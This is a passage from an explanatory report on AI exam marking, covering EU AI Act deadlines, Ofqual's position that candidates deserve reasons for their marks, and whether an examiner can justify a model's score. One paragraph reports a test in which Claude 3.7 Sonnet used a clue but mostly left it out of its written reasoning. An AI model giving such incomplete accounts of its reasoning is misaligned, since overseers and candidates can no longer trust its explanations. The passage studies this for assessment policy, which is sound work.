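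These duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An amending law postponed them from the original date of 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that this law took effect on 27 July 2026.

One exception could matter for flagging. TechRound reports that a provider can argue that a system on the list is not high-risk if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not influence outcomes, but the provider has to document the argument. A program that sorts scripts by question might qualify. The argument would be harder to make for a program that selects scripts for re-marking, because the selection affects whose grade can change.

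### Does a candidate deserve reasons as well as an accurate mark?

Even if a judge passed every check, its accuracy wouldn't settle whether its scores should be used in an assessment. Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker. In an article for Tes, a magazine for teachers, Ofqual says students can legitimately expect their work to be marked by trained examiners who use their judgment.

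Morley and Walland, who work for the exam organisation Cambridge University Press & Assessment, argue that an examiner can annotate a script, point to the relevant part of the mark scheme and defend the mark to a supervisor. Training, monitoring and professional responsibility give the examiner reasons to do this honestly. There is no such assurance that a model's explanation is honest. They cite a test by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a clue to answer questions. On one set of questions, it mentioned the clue in its written reasoning only 30% of the time on average.

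Technical methods can partly explain a mark. Some estimate how much each word contributed to it, but not how the words interacted. Others trace concepts inside the network and could eventually show whether the mark depended on the essay's argument or its length. For now, these tracing methods give incomplete results and require access to the model's weights.

The opposing case is that a candidate mainly needs the right mark. Universities and employers act on the grade and never see the reasons for it. Human reasons may not be so reliable either. Morley and Walland discuss research suggesting that people overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions, and they accept that two examiners can give the same mark for different reasons. Their defence of human explanations assumes an exam system that works well. The e-Assessment Association points out that examiners get tired and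 their standards drift. If a model were clearly more accurate, some candidates would surely prefer its unexplained mark to a less accurate one with reasons.

A score's average accuracy does not help a candidate whose own mark is wrong. Giving reasons for the mark lets the candidate find the mistake and challenge it. For example, if a board says that an essay lost marks because it ignored the second half of the question, the candidate can check whether it did.

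The two sides are partly talking about different things, namely an explanation of what caused the mark and a justification of it under the criteria. According to Williamson, experts can fully interpret some older marking programs, which calculate a mark from measurable features of the text. A completely accurate explanation of such a program's mark might be "too few long words", which doesn't justify the mark. A candidate who appeals needs the justification, and an examiner who reads the essay can provide it without knowing why the model printed a 4. If the examiner can't justify the mark, the board should change it.

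On this view, candidates are owed reasons, but the reasons don't have to come from the marker. That makes AI marking easier to defend in principle, but it also makes it more expensive, because the board has to keep enough trained examiners to handle appeals. It also leaves a fairness problem, because if only candidates who appeal get a human reading, those with confident parents or well-staffed schools may be the ones whose mistakes are corrected.
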